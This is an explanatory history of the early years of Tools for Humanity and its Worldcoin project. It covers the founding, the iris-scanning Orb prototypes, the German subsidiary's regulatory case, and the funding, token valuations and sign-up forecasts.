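# The founding and early history of Tools for Humanity, 2019 to 2022

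## The founding, as told by the founders and the records

Tools for Humanity is a technology company, based in San Francisco and Munich, that photographs people's irises to verify that each is a real person who has not signed up before. Sam Altman, Max Novendstern and Alex Blania founded it, in 2019 by most accounts. The company takes the photographs with the Orb, a sphere about the size of a basketball, and people who sign up receive cryptocurrency. The project was called Worldcoin until October 2024, when it was renamed World. Altman also runs OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and much of the argument over why Tools for Humanity exists concerns his role there.

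Nusca (2026) reported in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that in October 2026 the video-calling service Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting the company's checks to keep out malicious bots.

A token is a unit of value recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so its holder can transfer it without a bank. Worldcoin's token has the symbol WLD. Universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many to claim many shares or votes. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to one real and unique human, without revealing that person's identity.

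If a project promises every human a token worth $20 and accounts are free to open, someone with a thousand accounts can collect $20,000, and the token is no longer a currency that everyone shares. Anyone who wants to give money to the whole world must first prevent such Sybil attacks, and proof of personhood is one way to do it. The problem arises even when no AI is involved, which matters for the dispute over what the founders were trying to do.

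### A coin for every person

The idea of giving everyone a share of a new currency is older than the company. In *US Digital Currency*, an undated post on his personal blog, Altman proposed that the American government launch a cryptocurrency and distribute the first coins evenly among citizens and taxpayers. Everyone with a Social Security number would get two coins, one to sell at will and one to keep for ten years. Altman thought that the dominant cryptocurrency might not exist yet, much as Google came years late to internet search, and that a government could create a lot of new wealth for its citizens by backing the one that became dominant. He had published the post by 27 June 2018, when Ashworth (2018), in a reply with the same title, complained that Altman never explained how the new coin would fix bitcoin's faults.

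In that plan, the Social Security number limits each American to one share. No such number covers the whole world, so the Orb would later have to serve the same purpose.

By January 2019 Altman had dropped the government from the scheme. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on stage that month, in a conversation transcribed by Conversations with Tyler as *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*. Asked for the best case for crypto, Altman said he was excited about universal basic income but doubted that countries would introduce it soon. He could imagine a system that would "give every person on Earth a coin" and carry out redistribution beyond any government's control. He was attracted by the network effect, the tendency of a network to become more useful to each member as more people join. He did not mention bots. Altman had no such company to promote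 yet, so this interview is better evidence of his thinking than anything he said about Worldcoin afterwards.

Besides talking about basic income, Sam Altman helped fund research on it. In 2016 he paid part of the cost of a study that gave $1,000 a month to low-income people in Illinois and Texas, according to TIME's 2025 report *The Orb Will See You Now*.

### Novendstern's email to Blania

Novendstern had worked at Bridgewater Associates, Ray Dalio's investment firm, and at Wave, a money-transfer startup. These details come from the article that first made the company public, Bloomberg Law's *Altman Wants to Scan Your Eyeball in Exchange for Cryptocurrency* (2021), which NDTV carried in full. In a May 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, Blania recalled that Altman and Novendstern had been studying the idea for about six months before the real work started, and that both had other jobs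 at the time. The text of the interview in ChainCatcher's *Sam Altman talks about Worldcoin* (2023) was translated into Chinese and back into English, and it may credit some answers to the wrong man, so only the gist is dependable.

In 2019 the two were looking for technical people, and Novendstern emailed Blania, a German physics student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). TIME describes Blania as doing research for a master's degree, while *OpenAI's Sam Altman raises $115 million for Worldcoin* (Schwartz, 2023) describes him as a doctoral student. The email included a white paper, the document in which a crypto project sets out its design. Blania recalled that its ideas were still very general. He had read about bitcoin early but did not consider himself a crypto expert. He had also spent many evenings at Caltech reading Altman's blog. He drove to San Francisco, talked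 several times with Novendstern, and then interviewed with Altman.

TIME reports that Altman told Blania he was certain of three things. First, smarter-than-human AI was inevitable, and because of it, people would soon be unable to assume that a person was behind what they read, saw or heard online. Second, cryptocurrency and other decentralised technologies would change the world. Third, a crypto network needed scale to be worth anything. TIME published this account about six years after the conversation, and it presumably came from one of the two men.

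Altman had a precedent for growing to a large scale in PayPal, which his mentor Peter Thiel co-founded. PayPal spent less than $10 million of its initial funding on building its app and about $70 million on a referral programme, which gave $10 in credit to each new user and another $10 to whoever had invited them. Altman wanted to do something similar with a currency the project would create. In theory, each token would be worth more as more people joined.

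The comparison is loose because PayPal gave away its investors' dollars, and a $10 credit was worth $10 whether or not anyone else signed up. A new token costs its issuer nothing to create, so the issuer can promise tokens to billions of people, but they have value only if somebody else later wants to buy them.

Blania accepted and became a co-founder. He told Bankless that the team started as four people who had all just left university. Altman recalled that he had first imagined scanning everyone's palms; the team later settled on irises.

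### When the company began

Ithildin's *Tools for Humanity Corporation*, an anonymous online dossier on Altman's businesses, gives the date of incorporation as 26 June 2019. It includes a Delaware file number, which anyone can use to check the date against the state's register, but it reproduces no certificate, so the date is unconfirmed until someone compares it with a filing. The founders have been vaguer. In *Introducing Worldcoin*, an open letter for the token's launch on 24 July 2023, Blania and Altman (2023) wrote that they had founded the project "more than three years ago".

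| Date | What happened | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Altman describes a coin for every person on Earth | Conversations with Tyler |
| 26 June 2019 | Incorporation in Delaware | Ithildin |
| About July 2019 | Altman and Novendstern start studying the idea | Blania, in ChainCatcher |
| Late 2019 | Altman conceives the idea | Altman, in NDTV |
| January 2020 | Real work begins, with Blania on the team | Blania, in ChainCatcher |
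| Before 24 July 2020 | The founding | Blania and Altman |

Most of these dates fit a single sequence of events. Altman and Novendstern set up a company in the middle of 2019 and explored the idea alongside their jobs, Blania joined, and the founding team got to work in January 2020. Blania's "about six months" points to a date within weeks of the reported incorporation, which gives the dossier's date some support. This sequence also explains why writers disagree about the year. Counting from the incorporation gives 2019, the year on Tools for Humanity's website, while counting from when the full team started work gives 2020. Schwartz gave 2019 in the May 2023 article and 2020 six months later in *Sam Altman's role 'not expected to change' at eyeball-scanning crypto startup Worldcoin*.

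Only Altman's own date does not fit. He told Bloomberg's reporters in June 2021 that he had conceived the idea in late 2019, but he had described its core to Cowen in January 2019, and if the dossier is right, the company had existed since June 2019. Perhaps he meant the later plan, which included a scanning device, or he may have misremembered. Either way, his recollection was off by most of a year after less than two and a half years, and the accounts of motive rest on much older recollections.

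### What the founders said they were doing

In 2021 Altman told Bloomberg that the intention was to use cryptocurrency to spread money around equitably, and asked, "Is there a way we can use technology to do that at global scale?" Blania spoke of the many people without access to a financial system, and told the same reporters that the iris scan would stop people from registering several times. That same week, Fortune (2021) summarised the project as one about universal basic income and global wealth redistribution. At the public launch that October, the emphasis shifted slightly towards the spread of crypto itself. VentureBeat wrote that cryptocurrency had reached only about 3% of the world's population, and that a currency owned in common by billions of people could improve equality of opportunity. The Bloomberg and VentureBeat articles mention AI only when describing Altman's career.

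OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Worldcoin introduced World ID, which lets other websites use its proof of personhood to tell humans from bots. In May Schwartz wrote that the founders had first positioned Worldcoin as a basic-income company and that the excitement over AI had given it "renewed purpose". In their July letter, Blania and Altman listed telling humans from AI online among their main ambitions, right after economic opportunity. They put basic income last, as something AI might eventually fund. Fortune (2024) dated the new emphasis to the founding, saying that Altman and Novendstern had set out in 2019 to verify the "personhood" of the world's population and to build a mechanism for UBI.

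By 2025 AI had become the main reason given for the founding. TIME reported that Altman started the company because he foresaw an internet on which nobody could distinguish people from machines. Basic income was no longer part of the pitch, and Blania said he had recently "made the decision to stop talking" about it. But when the reporter put the new version to Altman, he would not endorse it. "It's not like, 'Oh, we've got to avoid the bot overrun' or whatever," he said, adding that he cared more about the good the project could create than the bad it could stop. A few days later, he told an audience in San Francisco that the company had needed a way of "authenticating humans in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

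AI might relate to Worldcoin in two ways. It could put people out of work, so that somebody has to share out the wealth it creates. It could also impersonate people, so that websites need a way to recognise humans.

There is good early evidence that Altman had unemployment in mind. In the January 2019 interview, he speculated about what might follow if AI "really does disemploy 80 percent of the world", and said that building artificial general intelligence and distributing it fairly was one of the things he was choosing to spend his time on. In March 2021, as ForkLog reported, he predicted that within ten years AI would create enough wealth to pay every American adult $13,500 a year. He proposed funding this with a tax on companies and land rather than a new currency, but he had publicly linked AI to payments for everyone before Worldcoin became public.

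There is much less early evidence of concern about impersonation. In a job advertisement that Bloomberg quoted in June 2021, the company promised a device "ensuring both humanness and uniqueness", so the Orb was always meant to reject fakes. But any machine that pays out for each pair of eyes it scans needs to reject fakes, including photographs that people hold up to the lens. The claim that Altman was already worried in 2019 about an internet full of convincing bots rests on what he and Blania said after ChatGPT's release, when the worry had become a selling point.

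That does not make the claim false. In 2021 the founders were addressing crypto investors and recruits in the middle of a crypto boom, and had as much reason to talk about currency then as they had to talk about AI in 2023. Blania says the outside world caught up. By his account, most people, including Silicon Valley investors, had called the founders crazy, but after ChatGPT the idea "started to make more and more sense". Recollections like these are good evidence of how the founders wanted people to see the project when they spoke. They deserve more trust when they do not serve the speaker's interests, as when Blania agreed in the Bankless interview that Worldcoin had been a crypto project from the very beginning. They cannot show which reason mattered most in 2019. The white paper that Novendstern sent to Blania might, but neither man quotes it in his published recollections.

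The most likely reading of the available evidence is that Altman first wanted to give everyone a coin, which required proof of personhood. Proof of personhood turned out to have a second use, which the founders emphasized most once people could see the need for it.

Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI voiced a common criticism when she told Schwartz in November 2023, "One Altman entity manufactures a problem, and the other sells a solution." If she meant that Altman planned this, the statements of 2018 to 2021 give her claim little support. But her remark fairly describes where his two companies had ended up by 2023, whatever anyone intended.

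### Who ran it, and Novendstern's departure

Altman was the first investor. In June 2021 he said that he was not involved in day-to-day operations and mainly served as an adviser, which may have understated his role. By November 2023 he was chairperson of Tools for Humanity, and a source close to the matter told Schwartz that Altman gave input on product design and joined all-hands meetings but still had no daily role.

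Blania was running the company by June 2021, when Bloomberg's reporters described him as the head of the venture. According to Schwartz, Altman and Novendstern founded the company and hired Blania as chief executive. Blania remembers becoming a co-founder after talking with them both. The two accounts are compatible, since startups often call an early recruit a co-founder.

It is less clear whether Novendstern was ever chief executive. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, lists him as "CEO & Co-founder" but gives no date. Ithildin lists him as chief financial officer and secretary. If he was chief executive, it was probably in the first year or so, before Blania appears as head, but no dated source lists him in that post.

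Novendstern left in 2021, according to Schwartz, who doesn't give the month. VentureBeat still named him as a co-founder at the launch in October, but that description would apply whether or not he still worked there, and the founders' photograph with the article shows only Altman and Blania. In March 2022 the company filed a Form D, the notice that American companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately. Ithildin reports that the form listed the company's officers as Blania, Altman and a Thomas Scott. No public record gives a reason for Novendstern's departure or supports guesses about a quarrel or a change of direction.

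Tools for Humanity no longer includes Novendstern in its account of the founding, which it now credits to Blania and Altman. Only those two signed the letter of July 2023. A biography of Blania on OpenAI's forum still lists Novendstern as a co-founder of the Worldcoin protocol.

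## From free bitcoin to an eye scanner: the prototypes and the German workshops

When the founding team began work in January 2020, it wanted to give away a currency but had no way to tell whether someone had already collected a share. Blania has said repeatedly that nobody wanted to solve this with a machine. He told BuzzFeed News in April 2022 that "we didn't want to build a biometric device, even", a remark quoted in *Do Not Taunt Happy Fun Orb* (2022), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter. A biometric device recognises people by measuring their bodies. According to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin shares details of open-source, iris biometrics-scanning 'Orb'*, the company said in January 2023 that it had not planned to make hardware, which is difficult and expensive, and started on the Orb only after deciding that nothing but biometrics would work.

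Altman remembers first imagining palm scans, which fits this story less well because it would mean biometrics were an option from the start. The reluctance was probably more about the cost and strangeness of building a scanner than about the principle of scanning people.

### Documents, vouching and bodies

In a Bankless interview carried by ChainCatcher, the founders said they had surveyed the industry and built demos of three approaches: government identity documents, a web of trust, and biometrics. The company later explained its choice of biometrics with arguments rather than demo results, so it is unclear how far the team developed the other two.

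The founders ruled out government documents at once because less than half of the world's population has papers that a computer can verify. Worldcoin's launch document, *How the Launch Works* (October 2021), instead cites an estimated 1.1 billion people with no recognised identity document, along with concerns about privacy and fraud. Blania also gave privacy as the reason in an article carried by StatNano (2022).

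A further objection in the project's white paper, copied in WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale* ("PoP" is proof of personhood), is that even a genuine passport does not show that its holder is claiming for the first time. The same person may also have a driving licence, or older papers with a different number and address, and no worldwide register connects them. Software that tries to match such records makes many mistakes, admitting some repeat claimants and turning away some newcomers. Criminals also sell fake documents, and an issuing office may be corrupt.

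In a web of trust, members vouch for one another. Existing members typically meet a newcomer in person or online and put down a deposit, which they lose if the newcomer is a fraud. A project called Proof of Humanity does this with face photographs and video chats. The white paper objected that people make mistakes, that deepfakes could fool them on video calls, and that deposits discourage members from vouching and exclude anyone who cannot afford to lock up money. The founders called the approach idealistic and unproven at scale, though they thought Worldcoin might add something like it later.

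These are good objections for a project that gives something of value to billions of strangers, but they matter much less for a community of a few thousand. In 2021 Worldcoin itself conceded that vouching might produce a robust proof of personhood if anyone could make it scale. Much of the argument depended on the ambition to reach everyone on Earth, which also made the biometric option harder.

### One person among everyone

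A phone with face unlock makes a single comparison, between the face in front of it and the one stored in its memory. To pay each person only once, a system must compare every newcomer with everyone who has already signed up, and each comparison is another chance for error.

Suppose a scanner mistakes two different people for the same person with probability f, the false-match rate. A single comparison avoids this error with probability 1 − f. If N people have enrolled and the comparisons are independent, a newcomer avoids a false match with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of a wrongful rejection is 1 − (1 − f)^N. The figures in this table are illustrative and don't describe an actual device.

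| False-match rate f | People enrolled, N | Chance that a newcomer is wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 0.0001% |
| One in a million | 1 million | about 63% |
| One in a billion | 1 million | about 0.1% |
| One in a billion | 1 billion | about 63% |
| One in a trillion | 1 billion | about 0.1% |

A false match rate of one in a million is excellent for a phone, but a network that checks each newcomer against a million enrolled people would wrongly turn away almost two in three. When the chance of a wrongful rejection is small, it is roughly the false match rate times the number of people enrolled, so a network that grows a thousandfold needs a scanner a thousand times as accurate to keep that chance the same.

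Worldcoin's target in 2021 was an error rate of one in a million for each eye and one in a trillion for both together. The combined rate follows only if the system requires both eyes to match and an error in one eye doesn't make an error in the other more likely. On that assumption, the billionth person to sign up would face a 0.1% risk of being wrongly rejected. The company estimated 0.05%, which is consistent with this because people who join earlier are compared against a smaller database, so the average risk is half the final one. At that rate, about 500,000 people out of a billion would be wrongly rejected.

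The scanner can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise someone who has signed up before. Worldcoin aimed for one such failure in 7,000 attempts. The software measures how much two scans differ and treats them as the same person if the difference is below a cut-off. A stricter cut-off wrongly rejects fewer newcomers but lets more people claim twice. Sharper photographs reduce both errors because two good pictures of the same eye look more alike, which is why the team spent so much effort on cameras.

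According to the white paper's estimate, face recognition would reject more than 10% of legitimate newcomers at a scale of billions of people, even in ideal conditions. Fingerprints wear down with age, and people can alter them with a cut. DNA could be accurate enough, but sequencing it is expensive and reveals much more about a person than their identity. Altman's first idea was to use palms. The founders told Bankless that this would work in theory, but that no commercial product existed, which ruled it out.

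The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, has a pattern so detailed that even identical twins differ. It is also hard to modify. The United Arab Emirates had already used iris recognition at its borders. The white paper gives a possible false-match rate for irises of one in 40 trillion. At that rate, with eight billion people enrolled, a newcomer would have about a 0.02% chance of being wrongly rejected.

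The arithmetic is sound and rules out any method with an error rate near one in a million. The inputs are weaker, because the 2021 figures were targets and all the comparisons between body parts come from a company explaining its choice of the iris after it had already built a scanner.

### Why a phone would not do

A phone app would have been the cheapest plan, since billions of people already own a camera, but WorldDAO's *The Orb*, a copy of the white paper's engineering chapter, gives two kinds of reason against it. The first is image quality. A phone camera captures too little detail across the iris, and in visible light most brown eyes reflect too little to show their pattern well. The second is fraud. Breaking into someone's phone requires looking like its owner, but to collect a second share of Worldcoin, a cheat needs only a convincing fake eye that matches no one already enrolled.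 Most phones also lack the secure hardware to prove that an image came from a camera and not from software imitating one.

Commercial iris scanners came closer, but they were designed for places such as border posts, where trained staff watch the person and the machine. Many relied on goggles to line up the eyes and keep out light. Independent contractors paid for each sign-up would operate the Orb, so the company had to consider that the operator might cheat too.

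### The talking Orb

Blania described the early prototypes to a reporter in Berlin for CoinDesk's *Inside the Orb* (2023). The English text in circulation, like that of the Bankless interview, was translated back from Chinese.

The project began as a plan to give people free bitcoin for proving that they were human. One early Orb had two eyeballs, a mouth, and a slot that dispensed physical tokens. It held 15 tokens, each containing the keys to real bitcoin, which are the secret numbers needed to spend it. The team hoped that people would take cryptocurrency more seriously if they could hold something, but soon gave up the idea. The device also spoke in a robotic voice, and at one stage it vibrated. The team used a 3D printer to make a new version every week.

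Tools for Humanity planned to create a new world currency, but it began by giving away bitcoin. Bitcoin may have been a stand-in until Worldcoin existed, since it let the team test whether strangers would accept a scan in return for digital money. It would not have worked for the full plan, because the company would have had to buy every coin it gave away.

The first live test took place in a German park. Blania approached two young women with the Orb and offered them free bitcoin for a scan while his colleagues watched from a distance. One asked whether he was crazy and refused, but her friend agreed. Later he and a small team carried the Orb around the streets of Berlin, where passers-by came up to ask what the shiny ball was. Voice instructions to move closer, further away or to the left confused them, and some took selfies with the Orb instead.

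According to the engineering chapter, the first prototype required each eye to be inside an invisible box measuring 20 by 10 by 5 millimetres. The team tried mirrors to help people line themselves up, but these worked in the laboratory and failed outside. The team then made the machine do the aiming. A wide-angle camera finds the eyes, and a movable mirror points a telephoto camera at them, so a person only needs to stand within arm's length. This system took about a year to develop. The team also added a battery that operators can swap, because none on the market lasted all day, and a ring of lights to guide people in places too loud for sound cues.

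Thomas Meyerhoffer, a Swedish industrial designer who had worked for Apple and Porsche, gave the Orb its final form, a chrome sphere 20 centimetres across that weighed about 2.5 kilograms. In CoinDesk's *Worldcoin, Now Valued at $1B, Has Grand Plans* (2021), Blania said of the finish that "by making it shiny it gets people's attention" and that they see their own reflection. According to the white paper, the sphere stands for the Earth, its interior tilts at the Earth's angle of 23.5 degrees, and a clear outer shell protects it like an atmosphere. The shell was also added, according to the same chapter, because the chrome coating deteriorated as people handled it.

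In January 2024, Blania said that the Orb's chrome eyeball design predated his involvement, according to Popular Science's *Worldcoin's eye-scanning, identity-verifying Orb will get a 'more friendly' face*. That is hard to reconcile with his own stories of the weekly prototypes, or with the white paper, which describes three years of development, including one year of small field tests. Perhaps he meant that Altman and Novendstern had already thought of a sphere.

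### What happened during a scan

The company published its engineering write-up in January 2023, after the early field tests. The 2021 launch document describes a production model, but operators were still using slower prototypes at the time. Some early Orbs may therefore have lacked some of the parts described in these documents.

1. The user's phone created a pair of linked keys, one public and one private, and showed a scrambled version of the public key as a QR code for the Orb to read.
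2. Sensors looked for signs of a living person. A thermal camera registered heat, and a time-of-flight camera measured depth from the time that light took to return. Software on the device used these signals to detect a photograph, a screen or some other fake.
3. The telephoto camera photographed both irises while lamps lit them at several near-infrared wavelengths, which the eye cannot see. A liquid lens, which changes shape to focus, adjusted within milliseconds.
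4. A processor inside the Orb reduced the pictures to an iris code, then known as an IrisHash, and signed it with a secret key to show that it came from a genuine Orb.
5. The company's server checked the signature and compared the code with all earlier ones. If none was close enough to count as a match, it stored the new code and the public key. Otherwise it refused the sign-up.
6. To collect the tokens, the phone sent a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement to be true and reveals nothing else. It showed that the phone held the private key to some public key on the list, without showing which, and a further marker prevented a second claim.

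The last step separates a person's eyes from their wallet, so that someone who studies the public record of payments cannot trace a payment back to an iris. The iris code is still not fully anonymous. Two photographs of an eye always differ slightly, so an IrisHash has to give similar images similar codes for the comparison to work, whereas an ordinary cryptographic hash would give them wholly different ones. Even if nobody can rebuild the picture from the code, as the company maintained, anyone with the database, the software and a fresh scan of a person's eyes could find out whether that person had signed up. In 2021 Blania also said that the company did not store the photographs, a claim that the field tests put in doubt.

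The check also takes place only at sign-up, so in this design it does not prevent a person from later giving the account to somebody else.

Outsiders can verify part of this account because the Worldcoin Foundation, a body set up to oversee the project, published the Orb's electronic and mechanical designs and its parts list. It withheld the designs of the tamper-detection system for security reasons, and those of a circuit board because they would have exposed a supplier's intellectual property. The files are good evidence that the cameras and sensors exist, but they don't establish how often the sensors catch a fake or what software a given Orb in a particular market was running.

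Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain Worldcoin was built to run on. He assessed the system in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). According to CoinDesk, he concluded that specialised hardware seemed to protect privacy quite well but to increase centralisation, because users had to trust whoever made the machines.

### San Francisco, Erlangen and Berlin

Sources disagree about where the company was based. CoinDesk wrote in October 2021 that Worldcoin was "based in Berlin" and had about 70 employees. In a 2023 feature, it named San Francisco and Berlin as the two main offices, with Blania dividing his time between them. Tools for Humanity gave its headquarters as San Francisco and Erlangen, a university town in Bavaria.

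The German subsidiary, Tools for Humanity GmbH (a limited company), had its official address in Erlangen. Its entry in the federal parliament's lobby register, Bundestag's *Tools for Humanity GmbH* (2023), gives the address as Allee am Röthelheimpark 41 and lists Blania as managing director. Its entry in the Bavarian parliament's register, Bayerischer Landtag's *Tools for Humanity GmbH* (2023), gives the same address as its main seat. Both entries date from April 2023, so they do not establish when the subsidiary began.

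The company probably chose Erlangen because Blania had studied there. The Org's *Alex Blania*, a career profile, lists a master's degree in physics from the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg and work from April 2018 to January 2020 at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, which is also in Erlangen. It lists his time at Caltech, from July 2019, as a visit for a master's thesis, which supports TIME's description of him over Schwartz's "doctoral student". The founders told Bankless that most of the first team came from Caltech or the Max Planck Institute, so several people who knew how to build an optical instrument may already have been living nearby.

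The company's addresses are more certain than what work was done at each. The American company was based in San Francisco, where Altman lived. The team tried the Orb on passers-by in Berlin, where CoinDesk's reporter met Blania and the head of product, Tiago Sada, and saw the old prototypes. Hardware work in Erlangen is a reasonable guess, but Blania did not tell CoinDesk which town the 3D printer was in. For mass production he had found an unnamed international manufacturer with a plant in Germany, and Biometric Update later reported a manufacturing facility in Bavaria.

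The Erlangen address determined which data protection authority would mainly supervise the company, a consequence the founders may not have considered in 2020. Under European Union law, a company active in several member states answers mainly to the authority where it has its main European establishment. Germany divides this supervision among its states, so the case went to the Bavarian authority, BayLDA, instead of one in Berlin. Austria's regulator explained in July 2024 that BayLDA was responsible because Tools for Humanity had its European headquarters in Bavaria, according to DataGuidance's *Austria*. The company also had a Berlin office, but the Bundestag's *Tools for Humanity GmbH* (2025) lists it only as a representation in the capital. By July 2026 the subsidiary's address had moved to Munich, also in Bavaria, according to the Bundestag's *Tools for Humanity GmbH* (2026).

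BayLDA opened its investigation in April 2023. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2025), describes Worldcoin as the first major Europe-wide case under Bavarian leadership. After coordinating with the other European authorities concerned, BayLDA announced its decision in *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024). The decision required the company to let everyone who had provided iris data have it erased, and to delete some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. The company told BayLDA it would appeal.

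## Secrecy, launch and money: the company's announcements against the outcomes

Tools for Humanity worked on the Orb for about a year and a half before Bloomberg published the first report on it, on 29 June 2021 (the date on Bloomberg Law's copy). Altman and Blania agreed to talk only after Bloomberg's reporters had uncovered details of the project and asked about them, according to the full text in NDTV. By then the project was not fully secret, because the company was describing its plan in an online job advertisement and trying the device on volunteers in various cities.

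Blania told the reporters that fewer than 20 prototypes were in circulation. Each cost about $5,000 to make, though he expected that cost to fall steeply. The company had recently raised about $25 million, but none of the investors Bloomberg contacted would discuss it. The next day Altman wrote on Twitter that the team would talk about the project "when they're ready" (Morris, 2021, *Silicon Valley is backing a new cryptocurrency*).

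The company remained wary of attention even after its public launch in October 2021. In January 2022 Misha Wilcockson, its interim head of marketing, told Orb operators that the company did not want much coverage until more Orbs were out and the token was live, according to messages that BuzzFeed News saw. Much of what the public knows about these years therefore comes from the launch publicity and from reporters' own investigations.

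### The announcement of October 2021

On 21 October 2021 the company unveiled the Orb and announced that it had raised $25 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Bloomberg had reported the same sum in June, so the announcement probably added the valuation and more investors' names rather than new money. According to VentureBeat, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture funding. Coinbase Ventures, Digital Currency Group, Multicoin and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital also invested. Individual backers included Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin Crypto Project Officially Launches* noted that Three Arrows and FTX had both collapsed by the time the token came out.

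Some outlets covering Worldcoin had financial ties to its backers. Digital Currency Group owned CoinDesk, Andreessen Horowitz had invested in BuzzFeed, and Bloomberg's parent company had invested in Andreessen Horowitz. All three outlets disclosed these ties, and BuzzFeed's coverage was critical.

A list of famous investors is evidence that they paid, but not that the technology worked or that they all wanted the same thing from it. In an article carried by StatNano (2022), Blania recalled that Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the team about seven months into the work that it did not understand "what a big deal it actually is". By his account, Dixon saw before the founders did that the identity system had uses beyond the currency. That would have been in about August 2020, well before ChatGPT. The article appeared only three weeks after ChatGPT's release, so Blania probably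 told the story before the AI boom made it useful.

### A $1 billion company and $3 billion of tokens

In March 2022 The Information reported that Worldcoin was raising $100 million by selling WLD tokens to investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Khosla Ventures. Two people with direct knowledge of the deal said it valued the total token supply at $3 billion. The Block's *Looking back at eyeball-scanner Worldcoin's tumultuous year* later shortened this to a raise "at a valuation of $3 billion", which sounds like a valuation of the company. The deal doesn't show that the company had tripled in value in five months, because the earlier valuation was of the company and this one was of its tokens.

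A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. If the $1 billion valuation included the new money, $25 million bought 2.5% of Tools for Humanity and a claim to that share of any future earnings. A token valuation is the price of one token multiplied by the total number of tokens planned. With a planned supply of 10 billion WLD, a $3 billion valuation works out to 30 cents per token. At that price, $100 million would buy about 333 million tokens, or 3.3% of the supply, but no ownership of the company.

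At the time, the company planned to give 8 billion of the 10 billion tokens to the public. So $2.4 billion of the $3 billion was, on paper, the value of coins it had promised to give away, mostly to people who had not yet signed up. The two valuations also cannot be added together, because the company's own prospects depended on the token. Blania told BuzzFeed News that the startup planned to make money mainly from the currency's appreciation.

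The price also fits poorly with what Worldcoin was offering the public. It first offered people $20 worth of WLD for a scan, then switched in late 2021 to 25 WLD. At the investors' price of 30 cents, 25 tokens come to $7.50. For them to be worth $20, the whole supply would have to be worth $8 billion. Early investors often get a discount for taking a risk, so the gap doesn't prove that the $20 was inflated, but no market price supported either figure.

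Trading began on 24 July 2023 and produced two more valuations. Fortune (2023) reported a first-day price of about $2.76 and a market value of $296 million. That value covers only the tokens then in circulation, about 107 million, or roughly 1% of the total. At the same price, all 10 billion tokens would be worth $27.6 billion, a figure called the fully diluted valuation. It assumes that buyers would also pay $2.76 for the billions of tokens not yet offered for sale. DL News reported that critics of such launches say the later flood of tokens destroys the price. CoinDesk's *Worldcoin Releases Tokenomics, Report Geofenced for Some Countries* (2023) reported that the maximum circulating supply at launch was 143 million tokens, of which 100 million were on three-month loans to trading firms outside the United States.

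The $100 million figure is fairly well supported, though the first report relied on unnamed people. Ithildin's dossier dates a Form D to March 2022, which fits a sale that month. A Form D lists how much a company has offered and sold, so it could confirm the amount but not the $3 billion valuation. In 2025 TIME put the total raised since 2019 at $244 million. The $25 million from 2021, $100 million from 2022 and $115 million from May 2023 add up to $240 million, which suggests the token sale went through at about the reported size, unless TIME added up the same press reports.

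The $3 billion price also dates from near the top of a funding boom. Venture funding for blockchain startups was $9.1 billion in the first quarter of 2022, then fell 82% within about a year, according to Crunchbase figures in Fortune (2023).

### Who would get the tokens

In October 2021 Blania told CoinDesk that 8 billion tokens would go to people around the world and 2 billion to investors and a future Worldcoin Foundation. Reports differed on how the 2 billion would be used. Tech Newsday's *More Than 100,000 Human Eyes Scanned for Free Cryptocurrency* (2021) reported an equal split between investors and the foundation, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2021) wrote in *Crypto project Worldcoin wants to give you coins* that the tokens would fund Orb production and early development.

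An investor presentation from December 2022 still gave an 80/20 split, according to The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin launches token with more than two million sign-ups* (2023). By then the 80% was for "users, operators and the ecosystem", a wider group than people who had looked into an Orb. The July 2023 white paper cut the community's share to 75%, with 13.5% for investors, 9.8% for the initial development team and 1.7% for a reserve.

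The change came in the seven months before the token's launch, when at least a million people had signed up. It moved 500 million tokens, enough to give 20 million people the standard 25 WLD each.

### The forecast of a billion users

The October announcement included a forecast of rapid growth. About 130,000 people had signed up. The company had 70 employees, and 25 operators were testing about 30 Orbs in 12 countries, with each Orb registering around 700 people a week on average. The company planned to increase production from November until operators were receiving more than 4,000 Orbs a month, or 50,000 a year. VentureBeat wrote that if the trend continued, more than a billion people would join within two years.

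The company's target of a billion people was arithmetically possible by its deadline. With 50,000 Orbs each signing up 700 people a week, 35 million people would join every week, and a billion would take about 29 weeks. But the Orbs would arrive gradually, so a fairer calculation starts from zero and adds 4,000 a month. After t months there would be 4,000t Orbs, with an average of 2,000t over the whole period. At about 3,030 sign-ups per Orb per month, the total would be roughly 6.07 million × t². That passes a billion after about 13 months, which left the company most of a year for delays.

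The figure of 700 sign-ups per Orb per week was already generous. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that 60,000 people had signed up in the previous four weeks, or 500 per Orb per week if all 30 were in use. An average of 700 would mean that only about 21 were in use. Company documents seen by BuzzFeed News also suggest that 700 was a good week's total. Operators typically had a target of 500, and those who exceeded 700 two weeks in a row qualified for another Orb.

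| Date | Sign-ups | Orbs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | – | fewer than 20 | NDTV |
| October 2021 | 130,000 | about 30 | CoinDesk |
| Early December 2021 | 230,000 | 30 | BuzzFeed News |
| April 2022 | almost 500,000 iris scans | – | BuzzFeed News |
| December 2022 | over 700,000 | – | StatNano |
| January 2023 | 1 million | – | The Block |
| July 2023 | over 2 million | about 200 | The Block |

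These counts all come from the company or its documents. The April 2022 figure is for scans or images, so it may differ from the number of people. Santiago Siri, a board member of the rival project Proof of Humanity, complained in the StatNano article that nobody could check how many identities were fake, "not even the Worldcoin people". But a company has little reason to understate its growth, so the figures are enough to show that the forecast failed.

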